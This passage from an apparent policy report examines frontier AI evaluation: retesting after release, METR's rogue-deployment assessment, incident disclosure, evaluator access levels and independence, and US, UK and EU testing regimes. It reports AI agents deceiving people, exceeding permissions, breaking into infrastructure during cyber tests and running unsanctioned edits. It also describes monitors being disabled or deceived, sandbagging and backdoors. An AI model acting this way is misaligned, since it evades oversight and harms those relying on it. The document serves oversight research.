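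That reassurance covered only staff use of one model. The July break-in came from cybersecurity tests, where OpenAI had not switched on the monitors it used for most of its internal coding work. In a test built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. Developers therefore need to test a model in both the research environment and the public product.

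### METR's assessment of four companies

METR has tried assessing companies at intervals instead of assessing each model at launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

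Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which unpublished facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve its final text.

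METR organised its evidence in the way a detective might:

- **Means:** agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive:** agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.
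- **Opportunity:** monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could be fooled. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or deceived its monitors with modest effort.

The last result overstates what a model could have done at the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, and models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

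The pilot did not assess how outsiders might misuse the models. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove unpublished details, and METR disclosed a removal only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

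Even so, periodic assessment has a clear advantage over a test at launch, because assessors see the company's strongest model, whether or not the company plans to sell it, and the monitoring around it. METR considers periodic assessment much more promising than launch testing for judging the risk from misalignment.

Periodic assessments can miss a model that is used internally between them. If a model spends six weeks in internal use before its launch and assessors visit on one date every 26 weeks, the chance that a visit falls within those six weeks is 6/26, or about 23 per cent. With a visit every 13 weeks, it is about 46 per cent. METR's March evidence could not cover the research model behind the July break-in, because OpenAI began training its new research models only in May and June. METR had warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months, and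 tentatively planned another round of assessment for late 2026.

GovAI's paper on embedded assessments recommends that assessors work continuously inside the company, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It would be sensible to also require a fresh assessment whenever a much stronger model enters internal use.

### What should trigger a new test after release

Apollo Research pointed out in 2024 that new affordances can make a released model more dangerous. Four kinds of change justify new tests, and each kind calls for a different test.

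| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new tool or connection to other software | Agent tasks that use it, and whether safeguards cover it |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals and behaviour, then any skill the new data could teach |
| A better scaffold or a larger token budget | The hardest capability tasks, especially those the model narrowly failed |
| Time since the last test | A sample of everything, using current methods |

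The last trigger catches gradual changes that no single update reveals, such as cheaper computing or better public jailbreaks. OpenAI has committed to both kinds of trigger. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, under EU provisions the company considers at least every six months whether to update its safety reports. It must also update them if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

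The word "materially" is hard to apply because a developer may need to run the test to learn whether a change was material. It would help to run a small, fixed set of tasks after every update, and to repeat the full testing if the score changes. The set should include some tasks that the model currently fails, because a new tool might make those possible.

### What monitoring and incidents add

Real use reveals behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, a million uses would include about ten cases. But a monitor that wrongly flags one use in a thousand would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, which would make those ten cases hard to find.

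Incident reports describe what went wrong and how. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that checks before deployment may not prevent every incident, partly because capabilities can appear unexpectedly afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what a report should include and what developers should keep in case investigators ask for it. Without saved transcripts and details of the set-up, investigators cannot tell whether an earlier test should have caught the problem.

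OpenAI's record shows how unreliable voluntary reporting can be. From mid-May 2026, its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, and the public learned of this from outside researchers and the press. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case resembled ones it had already shared. But repeated failures are also informative, because they show that the problem isn't confined to one setting.

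OpenAI then promised a disclosure framework. Its first six reports appeared in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company also introduced a new internal process for raising safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four more reports followed in October. OpenAI rated two of the four incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

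Evaluators cannot tell from a count of published incidents whether models are becoming more dangerous. The count can rise because models misbehave more, more people use them, or the company has started looking for incidents. Evaluators learn more by working out why earlier tests missed each incident.

A harder test would not have fixed the missed warnings or missing monitors in the July break-in, but the tests also encouraged agents to misbehave. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking benchmark, some of which may have no known solution, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Evaluators could reduce this risk by checking that tasks are solvable and giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

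Developers can also turn incidents into tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. OpenAI found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. However, a model may learn to avoid the known incidents and little else. Developers could guard against this by keeping some incidents out of training and using them only for the final test.

### Why open weights remove later options

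OpenAI could pause its long-running model, repair it and restore access because it controlled every copy. A developer who publishes the weights gives up this control and cannot monitor most use, force users to install a safer version or block a tool that somebody else connects to the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as one of ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety.

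A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore has to allow for years of better scaffolds and further training by strangers. A cautious developer can first offer the model as a hosted service and learn from several months of use before deciding. Incidents on the hosted service would show some of what could go wrong, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards.

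Tests of closed models also give some warning about future open ones. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking skill, defenders may have less than half a year before anyone can download a model with a comparable skill.

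### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now also cover the period before a model's release. Companies sign the EU code, while the other two are state laws.

Their requirements are most similar for internal use. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three require developers to plan for the risks of using their models internally, carry out the plan, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. The requirements are similar enough that the team designed a single report to satisfy all three. The team recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

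The rules also affect how companies treat training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the company's duties in the EU and California, covers severe harm from developing and storing models as well as from using them. Storage matters because someone could steal the weights before any release. Its examples of severe harm include a single incident to which a model materially contributes and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

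At release, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents this approach as a way to produce evidence for later policy and reports that it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California still has to settle practical matters, such as how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

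After release, the EU's code adds the six-monthly reconsideration that OpenAI has adopted, and deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents filling a wiki with edits don't fit neatly into either category. This is a serious gap, because an incident that does little harm can alert a developer to a problem before it causes serious harm. Reporting rules would be more useful to evaluators if they also covered agents that evade a control, regardless of the damage.

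In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would go further (Amodei, 2026). It would include outside testing and limits on the speed of AI-driven research, and companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally.

### What delay costs, and what it buys

Earlier tests are useful only if developers wait for the results. Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". During that time, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

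The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, modelled the effects. Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
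| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low. The delay has little effect because other research continues in the meantime, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model. All these figures are highly uncertain.

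Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei is describing the effect on a company's competitive position and Lifland is describing when dangerous AI arrives. A legal requirement would reduce the competitive disadvantage by making rivals wait too, at least those in the same country.

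A fourteen-day wait gives evaluators enough time for automated benchmarks and many agent runs, but not for a study like the laboratory trial with novices, which took eight weeks. Anthropic's wait also restricts only one use of the model, so staff could use it for other work before the tests were finished.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since problems involving groups of agents or very long tasks take longer to appear. Training could continue during this period, because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. An auditor could allow early use in an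 emergency, for example if a repaired model were needed to stop a harmful one.

The hash is valuable because it establishes which model the evaluators tested and when the waiting period began. But more time alone would not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in, but the company lacked monitoring of its tests and a clear rule about who had to act. A short wait with both would probably have helped more than a long wait without them.

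## Outside evaluators: access, independence and reporting

Outside evaluators can examine only what a developer gives them, however long it waits before releasing a model. If they have access only to the public product, they may miss abilities that safeguards or usage limits hide.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. They call access "black-box" if evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, "grey-box" if they also get fine-tuning and a limited view of the internals, and "white-box" if they can inspect and change everything. They also define three overall access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

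| What the developer provides | What evaluators can do with it | First included at |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries before release | Find obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks | AL1 |
| Raw chain of thought | Tell a refusal or poor effort from real inability | AL1 |
| A version without refusals or filters | Estimate what the model could do for someone who beat its safeguards | AL1 |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data | Bring out hidden abilities, and see what users could do by modifying the model | AL2 |
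| Log-probabilities | Measure rare answers with far fewer runs | AL2 |
| Activations and gradients | Use probes and steering, and look for sandbagging | AL3 |
| Full internal test reports and transcripts | Check the developer's own claims | AL3 |

Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each token. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, they can calculate the rate from a single query if they already know which answer to look for.

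Company documents also help evaluators. The system prompt may show that a model failed because its instructions told it not to answer, and the developer's own results may reveal a weakness the evaluators missed. But documents can't replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) may be very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for someone who has the full training data.

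The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or fix and rerun tests that fail. Even 20 business days would cover only half of the laboratory trial with novices.

### Reading the EU's "appropriate access"

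The code requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for large jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation results.

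This interpretation is reasonable but not official. Charnock and colleagues accept that the code leaves room for disagreement, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Their "best practice" is also stricter than common practice, since AL1 includes the 20 business days that many evaluators didn't get. Their case that AL2 is the current state of the art relies partly on access that companies offered in 2022 and 2023, and no company seems to have offered all of that access together.

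More access creates security risks. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a leaked record of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry trade secrets between them. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging their activity. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2, although setting up these protections takes staff time.

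### Why independence matters, and what developers do better

A developer that knows a test can train its model to do well on it, deliberately or not. It can also report only its best runs, or only the results with safeguards switched on. Outside evaluators have less reason to report results selectively, and they can use tests the developer has never seen.

Evaluations have failed in other industries. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road, a test the software had not been designed to pass. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. The agencies were separate companies but depended on the banks for business. An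 outside evaluator that depends on a developer for money or future access has a similar conflict of interest.

Developers still have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know the model best, can start as soon as a checkpoint is ready, and don't have to share secrets. OpenAI argues that some large worst-case experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. In one such case, it ran the experiments itself and had outside assessors review the methods and evidence. The reviewers found gaps that mattered to the decision, and OpenAI addressed them. This is sensible for very expensive experiments, but reviewers who can't run their own tests have to trust that the developer has shown them all the relevant results.

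Outside testing can also be dangerous, as AISI's July incident showed. OpenAI has said it will review how it handles third-party tests, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and will review when testers must stop.

### METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators with good access may still not be free to publish what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought, a guide to its Codex scaffold, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR used the models through an API, which lets software send queries to them. This was a generous form of what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access.

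OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that it can freely publish any part that relies only on public information. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still strongly supported the arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluation should be done before adding formal oversight.

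METR's candour makes its post more credible, but readers cannot learn from it about reports that other evaluators were unable to publish. Suppose evaluators run 20 tests under such terms and find serious problems in five, and the developers block four of those five reports. The public would see 16 reports, one of them unfavourable, so the rate of serious problems would appear to be 6 per cent instead of 25 per cent. If evaluators announced each test before it began, readers would at least know that four reports were missing.

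METR also pointed out that this kind of testing cannot establish whether models are just getting better at evading the developer's monitoring. Establishing that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators that kind of access. Within weeks, the company dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

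According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

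The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three write that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. They add that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models are to monitor.

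The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not described the violations, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But the dispute could affect outside evaluation whoever is right, because staff may stop talking to evaluators if they don't know what they may share. In the letter, the researchers say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect the company's secrets and the staff who follow them.

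### What OpenAI's embedded assessors may see and publish

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Embedded assessors work inside a company while employed by an outside organisation.

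Their access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

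The terms vary between organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

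METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including checkpoints and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. This is much closer to what METR said was missing from its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Goodfire will study model internals. As of January, no outside evaluator had publicly done this on a closed model. However, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

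Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to at least one internal-only model. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

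Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one OpenAI did not plan to release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has oversight of the company, will receive the full findings, but the public will not.

### Government testing in the US and the UK

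Governments can offer knowledge of classified threats, which private evaluators cannot. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

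Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners". Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, so the maximum roughly matches the EU code's 20. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework, which covers only cybersecurity, by its August deadline.

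The order rules out a mandatory licensing requirement, but participation may not feel entirely voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Competitors that saw this happen have a strong reason to cooperate.

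Under the order, the US government tests a covered model before other trusted partners get it. The order does not mention foreign testing bodies. If a developer treated AISI as a trusted partner, AISI might have to wait for the American tests to finish, which could leave it little time before a public release.

In the UK, AISI also relies on developers' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safeguards, along with details such as known weaknesses and filter scores. AISI publishes much of its work, including cheating rates for named models and a report on its own July incident. But it doesn't always identify the models, as in its study of 6,390 transcripts.

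The American framework is much less open. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require a public report, and access comes with nondisclosure terms. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not release information about the framework itself (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

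### How much secrecy is justified?

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published set of realistic attacks could help criminals, and developers could train their models on it. Companies may also share more with an evaluator who can keep a secret, and METR considers it valuable for companies to have that option.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. This is a practical concern because outsiders often find faults in published tests. Because Kirgis and colleagues could read the tasks in one airline benchmark, they could show that half of them were faulty.

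Withholding evidence can also make a company look safer than it is, as the unpublished examples of Anthropic's monitoring suggested to METR.

The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to attack methods, test questions and details of how models are built. They are much weaker for the number of tasks, the margin of error and the time evaluators had. A government could publish these figures even for a classified benchmark, though a precise score might help an adversary choose which model to steal.

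### What a report needs to contain

To check a result, others need to know what the evaluators tested, how hard they tried, and who could influence the report. The table separates this information from what evaluators can usually withhold.

| What readers need | What it lets them judge | What evaluators can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, safeguards, tools and time available | Which system the result applies to | Details that would help someone steal or copy the model |
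| The harm in question and what counts as success | Whether the test measures the right ability | Steps that would help an attacker |
| Scaffold, attempts, token budget and elicitation methods | Whether a low score could be too low | Working jailbreaks |
| Number of tasks, error margins, and excluded or cheating runs | How far chance or scoring choices affect the result | The questions, apart from a few harmless examples |
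| Sample transcripts | Whether the grading was right | Hazardous passages and personal information |
| Payment, approval rights, redactions and refused requests | How independent the evaluators were | Very little |

Evaluators sometimes have to delay publishing a finding, for example to give the developer time to fix a jailbreak. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* calls for warning developers about security vulnerabilities in advance. A flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it is clearly undesirable, is likely to help malicious people cause concrete harm soon, and has a feasible technical fix. The policy treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately, so that a developer cannot use the rules for security flaws to delay an embarrassing finding about deception.

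OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before publication, one of seven principles listed in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This would be reasonable with a fixed deadline, because otherwise a company could delay a report until a newer model had made it irrelevant.

Little systematic evidence exists on how well current reports meet these needs, and that evidence is discouraging. Most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined did not give a token budget. Developers also disclose little about training data, which evaluators need to judge what a model may have learned. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires data. OpenAI had stated in general terms that its o3 and o4-mini models learned from public information, data from partners, and material from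 users and trainers.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is much better. It describes METR's access and OpenAI's rights over publication, and shows how much the estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats cheating. But it doesn't state how many days METR had to test the model, which would help readers judge how thorough the testing could be.

### Accreditation, secure platforms and shared standards

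The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the government's process. Agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on money from AI developers, and they would probably catch many technical errors. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of them, so they are more independent of the companies than of the government. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would be a simple improvement, because companies currently cannot tell what would qualify them.

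Private evaluators could be accredited too, so that companies and governments know which ones are competent and can protect secrets. But accreditation alone would not make them independent, because a developer could still choose the accredited evaluator it expected to be the least critical, much as banks could do with rating agencies. An independent body could prevent this by assigning evaluators to developers, with a common fund paying for the work.

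A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a test without revealing the model's weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. This would make it harder to steal a model or to train one for the test. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves and similar tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Until these tools improve, evaluators can get much of the benefit by working on the developer's premises or through an API with extra functions, although the developer may then see the questions.

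Shared standards are the easiest of these proposals to adopt. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to test the property in question. It also requires evaluators to have a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing evaluations, which OpenAI hopes will inform emerging standards.

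Evaluators can cite a voluntary standard when a developer offers them too little access, such as three days with a public API. The standard works only if evaluators are willing to refuse such offers and the developer can't easily find another evaluator who will accept. Regulators could help by counting an outside evaluation towards a company's legal duties only if it met the minimum conditions.
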